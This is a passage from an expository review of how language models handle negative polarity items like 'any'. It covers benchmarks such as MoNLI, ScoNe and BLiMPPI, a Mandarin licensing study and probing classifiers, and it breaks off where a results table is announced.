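Both models' results matched every prediction, including those that do not follow from simple downward entailment. Bylinina and Tikhonov conclude that the models encode monotonicity as people perceive it, and that human data are a better standard than theory.

The agreement in the last three rows is evidence for the second conclusion, but weaker evidence for the first, because the experiment measured only how well "any" fits each context and did not test inferences. "Not" and "no" are very common and often occur with "any", so a model that had only counted how often each licensor occurs with "any" might well rank them above "few" and "at most" too. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the models' ordering with such counts.

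The GPT-2 measure is also biased against less predictable contexts. If adding "any" raises perplexity by a tenth in two contexts with perplexities of 100 and 200, the increases are 10 and 20, so the second context looks like the worse licensor. BERT's measure doesn't have this problem and mostly agrees with GPT-2's, so the bias probably doesn't explain the main pattern. BERT's preference for "at most" over "at least" is less certain, because the order was different when the researchers used the rank of "any" among all the words BERT might predict instead of its probability.

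### A prediction about numbers

Bylinina and Tikhonov then used the models to look for an effect that experiments on people hadn't tested. The linguist Crnič had suggested that "Exactly two of the boxes contain anything" is better than the same sentence with "98". The researchers varied the number from 2 to 90 in sentences with "exactly", "at least", "at most", "more than" and "fewer than". In both models, larger numbers made "any" fit less well.

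In BERT, the number could even change which expression, "at least" or "more than", was the better context for "any". "At least 2" was better than "more than 70" in 94% of sentences, while "more than 2" was better than "at least 70" in 68%. Both expressions are upward-entailing, so an account based on downward entailment predicts that "any" should be unacceptable with either, whatever the number.

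The researchers combined "at least" and "more than" with "five" and "seventy", and asked people which of two sentences was more grammatical. They recruited 968 people online and kept the 656 who did well enough on control questions. Each of these participants judged 16 pairs. People preferred "any" with the smaller number, as the models had predicted. They had no clear preference between "at least" and "more than", and the reversal wasn't statistically significant.

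This prediction was made before anyone had the human data. But the human test was less well controlled than the model test. Both sentences in every pair contained "any", so people may have preferred "At least five girls crossed any roads" to the version with "seventy" just because five girls crossing roads is easier to imagine. The GPT-2 measure subtracts the score for the sentence without "any", and the human experiment would have needed the same comparison to rule out this explanation.

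### Testing inferences directly

Researchers use natural language inference (NLI), the task of determining whether one sentence entails another, to test whether a model draws the inferences that go with NPIs. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced a test of this kind, MoNLI, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They took sentences from SNLI, a large NLI training set, and replaced a noun with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but the second sentence does not entail the first. Of the 2,678 pairs, 1,202 have the noun in the scope of "not" and 1,476 have no negation.

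Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained four models on SNLI and tested them on MoNLI. They then trained the models further on about 1,000 of the MoNLI pairs with "not" and tested them on pairs with different nouns. Half the pairs with "not" and half the pairs without it are entailments, so guessing would give 50% accuracy on either kind.

| Model | Pairs without "not" | Pairs with "not" | Pairs with "not", after further training | SNLI, before and after |
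|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBOW (ignores word order) | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% | 78.9%, 65.9% |
| BiLSTM | 73.2% | 37.9% | 93.5% | 81.6%, 74.6% |
| ESIM (LSTM-based) | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 87.9%, 56.9% |
| BERT | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.8%, 90.5% |

BERT's 2.2% accuracy is far lower than guessing would produce. It got nearly every pair wrong because it answered as though "not" were absent. It had almost no chance to learn otherwise from SNLI, where only 38 of the training examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, another training set with about 18,000 such examples, made almost no difference. Geiger and colleagues suggest that even those examples may not require this kind of reasoning.

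The improvement after further training is hard to interpret because all the new examples contained "not", so a model could do well on the test by learning to reverse its answers everywhere. CBOW reached 95.5% without using word order, but its SNLI score fell by 13 points, and ESIM's fell by 31. BERT's SNLI score fell only slightly, so it is the only one of the four models with good evidence of having learned when to reverse an answer.

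Geiger and colleagues also looked for this rule inside the retrained BERT with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal computation on one example with the same part from another. A simple algorithm solves MoNLI by working out which noun is more general and then reversing the answer if there is a "not". If BERT does something similar, replacing the vector that stores the relation between the nouns should change the answer predictably. They made this replacement at one position for every pair of examples, about 7 million times. Within one group of 98 examples, BERT always behaved as the algorithm predicts, and there were three smaller groups like it. Groups this large would be extremely unlikely by chance, but 98 examples are less than 4% of MoNLI. The result shows that BERT used such a rule for some nouns after retraining, but it doesn't show that BERT had the rule beforehand.

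### From "not" to scope

In MoNLI, a model only needs to check whether "not" is present. *ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) extended MoNLI with sentences in which a negation doesn't affect the noun, or in which two negations cancel out. The paper tested DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, after three kinds of training, and InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The InstructGPT figures are for the prompt that worked best overall, which included examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

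| Negation in the sentence | DeBERTa, general NLI data | DeBERTa, plus MoNLI | DeBERTa, plus MoNLI and ScoNe | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.0% | 96.2% | 100% | 99% |
| one, not affecting the noun | 86.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 97% |
| two, neither affecting the noun | 81.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 98% |
| two, both affecting the noun | 91.0% | 8.9% | 100% | 89% |
| one, affecting the noun | 5.0% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
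| two, one affecting the noun | 5.0% | 100% | 100% | 43% |

The first column repeats BERT's failure. A model that ignored negation entirely would get the first four rows right and the last two wrong.

The MoNLI column is the most informative. The simplest rule that fits the MoNLI examples is to reverse the answer whenever "not" appears anywhere. A model using that rule would fail on "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", because "not" has no effect on "horse". DeBERTa got 87.5% of examples like this right, so it must have used some information about scope that it didn't get from MoNLI. But it hadn't learned that two negations cancel, as in "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse", and it scored 8.9% on such examples until it was trained further on ScoNe's own examples.

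InstructGPT's failures depended heavily on the task. She and her colleagues also gave it unfinished stories, such as one about Glen, who is not a fan of learning math and finds out that his new school requires calculus. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to work out that Glen won't like calculus either. InstructGPT gave a coherent continuation in 92% of cases without examples and 95% with them. The stories may be easier for other reasons, since a model could guess Glen's feelings from the general tone. Still, the last two rows of the table clearly underestimate how well InstructGPT could handle negation.

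### Learning the wrong habit

MoNLI's downward-entailing examples all use "not", as *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) points out, so a good score on it doesn't show whether a model can handle "few" or "at most". Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, covered a much wider range in MED, a set of 5,382 problems with quantifiers, conditionals, adverbs and other operators. The five models they tested, including BERT, all scored below 55%. On downward inferences, every model scored lower than it would have by always giving the more common answer.

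The problems were difficult for people too. While building MED, Yanaka and colleagues asked three people about each of 15,339 sentence pairs. All three gave the logically correct answer for only 3,354 pairs, and none did for 3,650. People called some of these pairs unnatural. The researchers chose the test problems from the pairs with three correct answers, so MED is easier for people than a random sample of the pairs would have been.

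When they also trained models on additional monotonicity examples, the models improved on whichever direction of inference was more common in the new data and got worse on the other. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), who introduced those examples in *HELP*, found that the examples helped more when one word replaced another than when the inference involved "or" or an added modifier. So the models seem to have learned which answer is usually right for a certain kind of change, and applied it even when the context reversed it.

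### Does failure at inference count against semantic knowledge?

It seems odd to credit a model with knowledge of downward entailment because it puts "any" in the right places if it can't tell that "not holding plants" entails "not holding flowers". The model may have learned only a list of contexts in which "any" occurs. Bylinina and Tikhonov cite BERT's 2.2% and question whether poor detection of polarity explains it.

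The two results probably don't conflict. One study tested BERT as a language model, while Geiger and colleagues tested it after training on SNLI had taught it to treat the more general sentence as the one that follows. That rule gives the right answer nearly everywhere in SNLI, so a model could learn it even if its hidden states already distinguished negative contexts from positive ones. After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa applied the new rule mostly where the negation affected the noun, which also suggests that the results are compatible.

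The argument also fits people poorly. They use "any" correctly under "no" and "at most" but often reject the downward inferences those words support, and we don't conclude from this that they don't understand the words. Explicitly judging whether one sentence follows from another requires attention to the task and an understanding of the instructions, as well as knowledge of what the sentences mean.

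The evidence from NPIs still leaves a gap. A model could group "not", "few" and "rarely" together because "any" follows all of them, yet not use that group in inference. Retraining on inferences with "not" can't by itself settle whether it does, since the model may learn from the new examples that "not" reverses the direction of inference. A better test would train the model on inferences with "not" alone, then test it on "few", "rarely" and "at most". If the model already treats all four as one category, the reversal should carry over to the words it wasn't trained on.

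Researchers could also repeat Chemla's analysis on a model, checking whether it gives "any" a higher probability in contexts where it accepts more downward inferences. Jumelet and colleagues hypothesized that language models show the same link as humans, but looked for it in hidden states rather than in the inferences a model draws.

The newest model in these inference studies is InstructGPT, so the low scores are weak evidence about models from 2025 and 2026. High scores from current models would also be hard to interpret, because a model that reasons in writing before it answers can apply the rule for "not" explicitly. It could then solve every problem in MoNLI without using whatever makes "any" probable after "didn't buy".

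## Testing more items and more languages

Most of the tests described so far used "any" or "ever", the two least restricted NPIs in English. They can't detect a model that applies a single list of licensing environments to every NPI. Such a model would get "any" and "ever" right but also accept "\*I wonder whether the students have exactly been getting good grades", because questions are on the list. Tests in English also can't show whether a model has learned the rules of other languages. In many of these, the closest equivalents of "anyone" occur almost exclusively with negation.

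### Eight English NPIs in nine contexts

DeCarlo and colleagues tested whether models have learned a separate restriction for each item. They scored the models against this table, adapted from Hoeksema. A plus means the NPI is acceptable. "Squat" is an informal word for "anything", as in "He doesn't know squat".

| NPI | Negation | Embedded yes-no question | Direct yes-no question | Wh-question | If-clause | "all of the ... that" | "the only ... that" | Superlative | "only" |
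|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| ever | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| remotely | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | + |
| any (better) | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | − | + |
| yet | + | + | + | − | + | − | + | + | + |
| anymore | + | − | − | − | − | − | + | − | − |
| squat | + | − | − | − | − | − | + | − | − |
| exactly | + | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |

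Hoeksema based these judgments on the linguistic literature and a search of texts rather than an experiment. The four researchers, all native speakers, agreed with them.

For each NPI, the researchers wrote six sentence frames, such as "laws have done any harm", and put 12 openings in front of each, which made 576 sentences in all. The openings included "No", "Is it likely that" and "They will notify everyone if the". Two of the openings, "The" and an empty one, formed a null context that licenses no NPI. They tested 89 transformers with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. Of these, 46 were masked models, 17 were left-to-right models, and 26 were versions of T5, which reads a sentence with a gap and generates the missing words.

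The researchers subtracted the NPI's log-probability in the null context from its log-probability in each of the other contexts. This adjusted score is half of a difference-in-differences, because it has no control word. If "I wonder which" made "any" and several other words more probable at the same position, "any" would get a positive score even if the model had learned nothing about licensing.

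The researchers then calculated, for each model and NPI, how well the adjusted scores matched the pluses and minuses in the table. They used the point-biserial correlation, which relates a number to a yes-or-no label. In its standard form, it is:

```
r = (m₁ − m₀) / s · √(n₁ · n₀ / n²)
```

Here m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores in contexts that do and don't license the NPI, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of items of each kind, n is their sum, and s is the standard deviation of all the scores. The correlation can be 1 even when the model makes the NPI more probable in contexts that don't license it. This would happen if "exactly" scored 4 under negation and 1 in each of the other eight contexts, which don't license it.

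### Do wider NPIs come out better?

DeCarlo and colleagues used regressions to find out what predicts a high correlation. They counted how many of the nine contexts license each NPI, from 1 for "exactly" to 9 for "ever", and called this its licensing number. Across all models, both a higher licensing number (coefficient 0.196) and more parameters (0.230, on a log scale) predicted a better match with the table. When they analyzed the three types of model separately, however, both effects were significant only for T5.

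"Exactly" was a clear exception. It has the lowest licensing number but was among the models' best items. The researchers suggest that it may be easy to learn because only negation licenses it. That can't be the whole explanation, since "anymore" is licensed in only one more context and was among the worst items for masked models and T5. Güven and colleagues later described the study as showing that models learn items with fewer environments more easily. That is true of "exactly", but overall the models did better on items with more environments.

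The trend also depends on a doubtful comparison. All nine contexts license "any" and "ever", so n₀ is zero for both, and the correlation is undefined unless the null context is included. The paper describes leaving the null context out but still reports values for both words. If the researchers did include it for this step, the test was easier for "ever" than for "yet". For "ever", a model would only have to separate licensing contexts from a plain statement, while for "yet" it would also have to separate superlatives from wh-questions. This difference could produce a positive effect of licensing number even if the models had learned both words equally well.

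The researchers repeated the analysis for each context, asking whether a model favors the NPIs that the context licenses over those it doesn't. They excluded negation, which licenses all eight NPIs. If-clauses gave the best match overall. They have an explicit marker, "if", and were by far the most frequent of these contexts in two annotated collections of English text, with 1,960 examples against 142 for "only". More frequent contexts generally did better, so either the marker or the frequency could explain the result. Embedded wh-questions such as "I wonder which laws have done any harm" had correlations near zero in left-to-right models.

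Contexts that license more NPIs had lower correlations, mainly in small models. If the logarithm of model size is base 10, as in the paper's graphs, the coefficients imply that this disadvantage disappears at about 75 billion parameters. But most of the contexts license four or five of the eight NPIs, so the result depends heavily on two exceptions, "the only", which licenses seven, and superlatives, which license three.

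DeCarlo and colleagues doubted that larger models and more data would lead to fully human-like behavior. The newest models they tested date from 2023, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The table is still a good test, because a model can't do well on it by learning one list of environments for all NPIs.

### Licensing entropy

Güven and colleagues measured the range of an item's environments from how people use it in text. For each word, they counted how often it occurs in each licensing environment and calculated the entropy of that distribution:

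```
H(ℓ) = − Σ pₑ · log₂ pₑ
```

Here pₑ is the share of the word's occurrences in environment e. A word used 90% of the time under negation and 10% in questions has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while one spread evenly over four environments has 2 bits. Unlike the licensing number, entropy depends on how often the word occurs in each environment, so an NPI licensed in nine contexts can have low entropy if people nearly always use it with "not".

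They expected accuracy to fall as entropy rose, and tested this on the 89 of 173 words that occurred with a licensor at least 40 times. The expected correlation was significant for the larger Goldfish models, each trained on a single language, but for only one of 12 multilingual models, Gemma-3 27B. Some models were instead more accurate on high-entropy words.

The languages in the sample probably explain much of this. Most of the words with the highest entropy are Dutch or English, and a model trained mainly on English will do well on English words whatever their entropy. Comparing words within one language would separate a word's difficulty from the model's familiarity with the language.

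The measure is also flawed because the program that labels the environments puts every occurrence it can't classify into a single "other" category. In languages such as English and German, it found a licensing environment for only 56% of occurrences. Some of the measured entropy therefore reflects ambiguous words and missed licensors.

The two studies also use different tasks. To do well with "exactly" in the table above, a model has to favor negation over eight other contexts, several of which license most NPIs. In a minimal pair, it may only have to prefer a sentence with "not" to the same sentence without it. A word licensed in few contexts could therefore be hard on the first task but easy on the second.

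### Negative concord

In many languages, the word for "nobody" doesn't make a sentence negative by itself and has to occur with a negated verb. "Nobody came" is "Nikt nie przyszedł" in Polish, literally "nobody not came", and "Hiç kimse gelmedi" in Turkish, where the negation is part of the verb. This pattern, in which two negative-looking expressions together express one negation, is called negative concord, and words like "nikt" are called negative concord items.

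Whether an item needs negation can also depend on its position. In Spanish, "No vi ningún resultado" ("I didn't see any result") needs "no", but "Nadie bebe leche" ("Nobody drinks milk") does not, because "nadie" comes before the verb. Linguists call this non-strict negative concord. A test builder who deleted negation without checking the item's position would label some acceptable Spanish sentences as unacceptable.

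Güven and colleagues follow the linguist Haspelmath in treating negative concord items as a subgroup of NPIs, although questions, comparatives and conditionals rarely license these items. A model can learn where "nikt" may occur by learning that it goes with "nie" in the same clause, much as it learns that a plural subject goes with a plural verb. A perfect score in Polish is therefore weak evidence that the model groups "not", "few" and "if" together, as English requires.

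### Results in 33 languages

Güven and colleagues made BLiMPPI by editing real sentences into minimal pairs. It has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages, 21 of which have negative concord. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the mean gives each language equal weight.

| Model | Mean, 33 languages | English | Slovak | Norwegian Nynorsk | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 88.5 | 99.1 | 68.0 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
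| Llama-3.1 70B | 94.6 | 99.1 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 85.1 |
| Aya 32B | 89.0 | 98.6 | 82.7 | 63.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 87.9 | 98.1 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 68.1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 93.5 | 98.6 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 96.5 | 98.1 | 91.5 | 93.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.9 | 99.1 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.4 | 98.1 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.7 | 98.6 | 78.9 | 76.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 90.9 | 98.1 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 76.6 |
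| Apertus 8B | 94.4 | 98.6 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 87.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 96.8 | 98.1 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Goldfish, 100 MB of text | 86.5 | 86.3 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 76.6 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | 94.8 | 92.9 | 96.3 | not available | 91.5 |

All 12 multilingual models score above 98% on English, so the English pairs hardly separate them. On Icelandic, the same models range from 53.2% to 93.6%. The small model trained on 1 GB of Icelandic text matches or beats ten of the 12, so Icelandic isn't unusually hard to learn. On Slovak, the Goldfish model beats all 12. The low scores are more likely due to some multilingual models having been trained on too little text in these languages.

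Small samples make some of the scores unreliable. The Nynorsk set has only 30 pairs. The Icelandic set has 47, so one pair changes the score by about two points. Indonesian has 6 pairs but counts as much toward the mean as Russian, which has 4,199. The Slovak result is more reliable, since it uses 294 pairs.

The mix of training data seems to matter more than model size. Apertus 8B scores higher than Qwen3 32B, and about 40% of the Apertus training data is in languages other than English. For Llama, Aya and Qwen, accuracy in a language rises significantly with the amount of text in that language in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. There is no significant rise for Gemma and Apertus, whose developers deliberately covered many languages. This evidence is indirect because Güven and colleagues had information about the training mix only for Apertus and Goldfish.

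The multilingual models scored about the same on languages with negative concord (92.1% on average) as on the rest (91.8%), although the distance between licensor and NPI did affect their scores. The 5-gram and Goldfish models scored about 3 to 4 points higher on languages with negative concord, but faulty test pairs may explain part of that gap. In the audit before the final corrections, speakers flagged at most 7% of judgments in languages with negative concord, compared with 20% in German and 30% in English.

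The small Goldfish model scored only 62.7% on Turkish, its lowest result in any language. Güven and colleagues hypothesize that the way the model divides words makes the licensor harder to detect. The Turkish negative suffix "-ma" looks the same as a suffix that turns verbs into nouns, and Goldfish splits "duymadı" ("didn't hear") and "duymayı" ("hearing", as an object) so that both begin with the token "duyma". The model therefore has to use what comes after that token to tell whether the verb is negative. More training text evidently helps, since the larger Goldfish model scored 93.2%.

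Güven and colleagues also compared BLiMPPI with MultiBLiMP, a benchmark of subject-verb agreement. On the 28 languages in both benchmarks, six models averaged 89.7% on NPIs and 94.4% on agreement. Gemma-3 27B did equally well on both, while OLMo-2 32B scored 11.3 points lower on NPIs. They conclude that a model needs more exposure to a language to learn NPIs than agreement, because NPIs are much rarer.

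Some of the gap may come from the test sentences. EuroLLM 9B scored 67.8% on Icelandic agreement but 6.4% on Icelandic NPIs, far below the 50% that guessing would give. A model that hasn't learned a negative word may score the sentence without it higher, especially if removing the word makes the sentence shorter. Length may therefore matter a lot for models that haven't learned a language, although it seems to have little effect on those that have.

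BLiMPPI has no pairs for conditionals, comparatives or imperatives, so it can't show whether a model's success with "if" in English extends to other languages. Güven and colleagues also left out French, Italian and Portuguese because negation in these languages is changing and judgments vary, and Arabic because its choice of negative word was too complicated for their rules. They excluded Japanese and Korean because of problems with the available data.

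### Turkish, Tatar and Chinese benchmarks

Several benchmarks for single languages include NPIs among many other constructions. *TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 Turkish NPI pairs. The researchers wrote 100 of them with help from a masked language model, which then generated the rest as variants. They also asked 30 native speakers to rate a sample of the sentences from 1 to 7. The average gap between acceptable and unacceptable NPI sentences was 1.91 standard deviations, the second largest of 16 constructions. Turkish speakers seem to have clear judgments on these sentences, whereas English speakers often disagreed with linguists about "any".

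Most BLiMPPI pairs remove the negation, but Başar and colleagues often insert an NPI into a positive sentence. "Kalabalığın önünde şarkı söyledim" ("I sang in front of a crowd") becomes unacceptable with "hiç" ("ever") before "şarkı". The unacceptable sentence is then longer, so a model could pass just because the extra word lowers the sentence's probability. To rule this out, a researcher could also insert "hiç" into the negated sentence and check that this lowers the probability much less.

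*TatBLiMP* (Saetov and Gaynullin, 2026) used the same kind of insertion for Tatar, a language related to Turkish with about five million speakers. Only 80 of its 1,248 pairs test NPIs, and the main results combine all 16 constructions. As with Slovak, a small amount of training in the right language helped more than a much larger model size. A model with 125 million parameters trained only on Tatar scored 97.4%, while Gemma-4-31B scored 92.4% and gpt-oss-120b 80.3%. Dividing each sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes, to reduce length effects, lowered the small model's score by less than 2 points and gpt-oss-120b's by more than 12.

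Güven and colleagues report that NPIs were among the hardest Chinese constructions for the models that Liu, Shen and colleagues tested in *ZhoBLiMP* (2024). *ZhoBLiMP* uses "rènhé" (roughly "any") under negation and in conditionals, questions and the complements of certain verbs. *SLING* (Song, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) tests "shénme" ("what" or "something") under negation. Neither benchmark tests "shénme" with words like "perhaps", where Mandarin differs most clearly from English.

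### Does a model apply the English rule to Mandarin?

Tang tested those contexts in November 2026. Negation, questions and conditionals fit both theories of licensing, but "perhaps" and "only" each fit just one. "Perhaps" is nonveridical but not downward-entailing, while "only" is downward-entailing, if we use Strawson entailment, but not nonveridical.

English "any" is acceptable with "only" and not with "perhaps". Linguists have argued that Mandarin "shénme", in the sense of "something", is acceptable in nonveridical contexts, so it should show the opposite pattern. "Zhāng Wěi zuótiān kěnéng mǎi le shénme dōngxi" ("Zhang Wei perhaps bought something yesterday") is natural, but the same sentence with "only" should be worse. If a model applied the English rule to Mandarin, "perhaps" would not make "shénme" more probable.

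Tang wrote 48 matched sentence frames in the two languages, half about things ("bought anything") and half about people ("met anyone"), and put each in 21 contexts. With three possible objects, this gave 6,048 sentences per model. The 12 main models had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. As in the scoring method described earlier, Tang compared the target with "those things" or "those people" and subtracted the same difference in a plain statement. The resulting difference-in-differences (DiD) was then divided by its value under negation:

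```
L(context) = mean DiD(context) / mean DiD(negation)
```

An L of 1 means the context favors the target as much as negation does, and an L of 0 means it favors the target no more than a plain statement does.

Tang registered the criteria before running the main study. A model counted only if negation and yes-no questions favored the target in both languages, reliably and in at least 70% of frames. The Mandarin side covered three classes of context: possibility ("perhaps"), necessity ("surely") and evidence ("apparently"). A class passed if its L was reliably above zero in Mandarin, higher than in English, and higher than for two groups of ordinary adverbs, such as "already" and "secretly". The English side covered "only", "the first to" and "regret", where L had to be above zero in English and higher than in Mandarin. To pass a side, a model needed two of the three classes.

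Eleven models passed the gate, and the table shows their averages. Qwen3-8B failed because negation had no reliable effect on "shénme", which made its L values meaningless.

| Context | Prediction | Mean L, Mandarin | Mean L, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| "perhaps" and similar | Mandarin only | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| "surely" and similar | Mandarin only | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| "apparently" and similar | Mandarin only | 1.53 | 0.03 |
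| "only" | English only | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| "the first to" | English only | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| "regret" | English only | 0.13 | 0.25 |

All 11 models, including the smallest and the two with no instruction training, passed all three classes on the Mandarin side. The result also held with another control object and when Tang divided by the average effect of negation, questions and conditionals. So an unusually weak effect of negation in Mandarin can't explain the high values.

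Three of the 11 models passed the English side, short of Tang's target of half. The models had learned something about these contexts, because "only" reliably favored "any" in 10 models and the other two contexts did so in all 11. But the effects were much weaker than under negation, and many models also favored "shénme" in these contexts. Tang also tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its English result was no stronger. Most models did show the English pattern, however, when Tang asked them to choose between sentences.

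The Mandarin prediction for "only" may be too strong. A native speaker, who was also the study's author, accepted almost all the Mandarin target sentences, including those with "only". Three language models had given 11 of these sentences low ratings, but the speaker accepted 8 of them when given a suitable situation, for example one in which "someone" means a particular person the speaker had hoped to see. A model that rates "shénme" as somewhat acceptable with "only" could therefore be right about Mandarin. Ratings from people outside the study would help settle this.

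Tang's results are good evidence that the models have learned restrictions specific to Mandarin. The Mandarin adverb meaning "perhaps" made the indefinite more probable, but its English equivalent did not. A model that applied the English rule to Mandarin would have treated the two adverbs alike.

It's less clear that the models have learned nonveridicality as a general rule. They could have learned separately which Mandarin adverbs often occur with "shénme". One reason to take this possibility seriously is that the values for "apparently" are 50% higher than those for negation, which nonveridicality alone doesn't predict. A stricter test would use nonveridical expressions that rarely or never occur with "shénme" in the training text. If those also made "shénme" more probable, familiar combinations could not explain the result.

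## Training classifiers on a model's hidden states

A model that makes "any" more probable after "not", "rarely" and "if" may represent these words as members of one category, or it may have learned a separate association for each. Both would produce the same probabilities, so researchers examine the model's hidden states to distinguish them. Researchers can't interpret the numbers in a hidden state just by reading them, so they train a diagnostic classifier (or probe), a small program that learns to predict a linguistic property from those numbers alone.

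### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an LSTM's hidden states distinguish contexts that license NPIs from contexts that don't. The researcher first chooses a layer of the network and a position in the sentence, for example the last layer at the word just before the NPI. The next step is to run many sentences through the model, save the hidden state at that point in each, and label it 1 for a context like "Bill did not buy" and 0 for one like "Bill did buy". A linear classifier, the simplest kind, has one weight for each number in the hidden state:

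```
score = c · h + b = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + ... + c₆₅₀h₆₅₀ + b
```

Here h is the hidden state, c is the list of weights and b is a constant. The classifier predicts 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts c and b to fit the labels but doesn't change the language model. The researcher then measures the classifier's accuracy on sentences not used in training.

That accuracy means little without a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the usual baselines, which include always guessing the most common label, training the classifier on fixed word vectors, and training it on the hidden states of a network with random weights. The random-weight baseline can be surprisingly strong. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear classifiers to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an LSTM-based model. They reached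 97.2% accuracy on its first layer, and still reached 96.3% after replacing the trained LSTM with an untrained one that used the same word vectors.

### Why a linear classifier

A more complex classifier might find more, but a linear one suits a language model because the model's own last step is linear. If w(v) stands for the output layer's weights for the word v, the model's preference for "any" over "the" is:

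```
log P(any | h) − log P(the | h) = [w(any) − w(the)] · h + constant
```

Let h↓ be the hidden state in a licensing context and h↑ the one in the matching context without a licensor. Subtracting the preference in the second from the preference in the first removes the constant:

```
DiD = [w(any) − w(the)] · (h↓ − h↑)
```

This is the difference-in-differences from earlier, measured at a single word. It is a weighted sum, so if an LSTM consistently favors "any" in licensing contexts, a linear classifier should be able to find the difference in the last layer just before the NPI. Jumelet and colleagues chose that position for this reason. At earlier words, the LSTM may encode the same information differently and convert it later.

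The argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the layers above them can compute non-linear functions. If a linear classifier fails on a middle layer of a transformer, the information may still be there. A classifier's success on the last layer only shows that the output layer could use the information.

### Finding where scope ends

Jumelet and Hupkes used a linear classifier to test whether an LSTM keeps track of a licensor's scope. They gave every word in their Google Books sentences one of five labels:

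```
The man that died did | n't | have | any | relatives | , but he died peacefully .
          1           |  2  |  3   |  4  |     3     |             5
```

The labels stand for words before the licensor (1), the licensor (2), words inside its scope (3), the NPI (4) and words after the scope (5). The classifier predicted each word's label from the LSTM's last hidden state after it had processed that word. Jumelet and Hupkes took about 250,000 labeled words from 32,000 sentences and used 90% of them for training. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on sums of GloVe vectors. GloVe gives each word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words it tends to occur near.

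The classifier scored 89.7% on the LSTM's hidden states and 72.5% on the summed word vectors. Jumelet and Hupkes also published full counts of correct and incorrect labels for 3,000 sentences. These give the following accuracies for each label:

| Correct label | Number of words | LSTM hidden states | Summed word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the licensor | 16,477 | 90.4% | 67.8% |
| licensor | 3,007 | 95.4% | 61.4% |
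| inside the scope | 15,858 | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| NPI | 3,022 | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| after the scope | 8,656 | 75.2% | 50.5% |

The baseline correctly labels nearly as many of the words inside the scope as the classifier trained on the LSTM's hidden states, but only because it uses that label too often. There were 15,858 words inside the scope, but the baseline gave that label to 24,302 and was right 58% of the time. The classifier trained on hidden states used the label 16,748 times and was right 87% of the time.

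The difference is much clearer on words after the scope. The baseline wrongly placed 4,003 of these 8,656 words inside the scope, compared with 1,286 for the LSTM. A sum of word vectors can show that the sentence contains "not", but it doesn't preserve word order, which is needed to tell whether the scope has ended.

The classifier is most accurate on the label for NPIs, but this result is the least informative. The LSTM has processed the word "any" before the classifier gets the hidden state, so the classifier only has to recognize which word came last. Every NPI in the corpus also has a licensor, so the classifier never has to distinguish a licensed "any" from an unlicensed one. Even with summed word vectors instead of the hidden state, the classifier reaches 88.3% accuracy.

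The classifier correctly labeled 90.3% of the first words after the scope. Jumelet and Hupkes attribute most of the later errors to longer sentences in which it mislabeled a large share of the words after the scope. Errors were concentrated in certain sentences. With the LSTM's hidden states, the classifier labeled every word correctly in 56.8% of sentences. If its errors had been spread evenly over all the words, only about 16% of sentences would have had none. The baseline labeled every word correctly in 22.1% of sentences.

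These results are good evidence that the LSTM's hidden states contain more than a set of words, but weaker evidence that they represent scope itself. In all four labeled examples in the paper, a comma or "and" immediately follows the scope. A rule that started the scope at the negative word and ended it at the next comma or conjunction would get all four right without using c-command. A better baseline would apply this rule. A researcher could also run the trained classifier on "\*The managers that respected no guard have had any luck" and check whether it places "have had" inside the scope of "no".

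### Looking for a single category

In 2021, Jumelet and colleagues tested whether an LSTM's hidden states represent all downward-entailing contexts as one category. Warstadt, Cao and colleagues had trained classifiers on BERT, and Jumelet and colleagues used their template sentences with their own five LSTMs. They trained a classifier on the hidden state just before the NPI, so it couldn't succeed by recognizing "any". It had to tell contexts such as "A lady rarely" from contexts such as "A lady sometimes". Half of the contexts were downward-entailing, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

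When they divided the sentences at random, with 90% for training, the classifier reached 97%. It could do this even if the LSTM had no category shared by the nine environments. Suppose the LSTM marks each environment in its own way, with one number in the hidden state that is high after "rarely", another that is high after "if", and so on. A linear classifier can give all nine numbers a positive weight. It would get nearly every test sentence right, because the training sentences included examples of all nine environments.

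In a stronger test, Jumelet and colleagues trained the classifier on eight environments and tested it on the ninth. If the LSTM marked each environment separately, the classifier would not learn to use the number that marks the held-out environment, and it would do no better than guessing. The table shows the mean accuracy and standard deviation across the five LSTMs.

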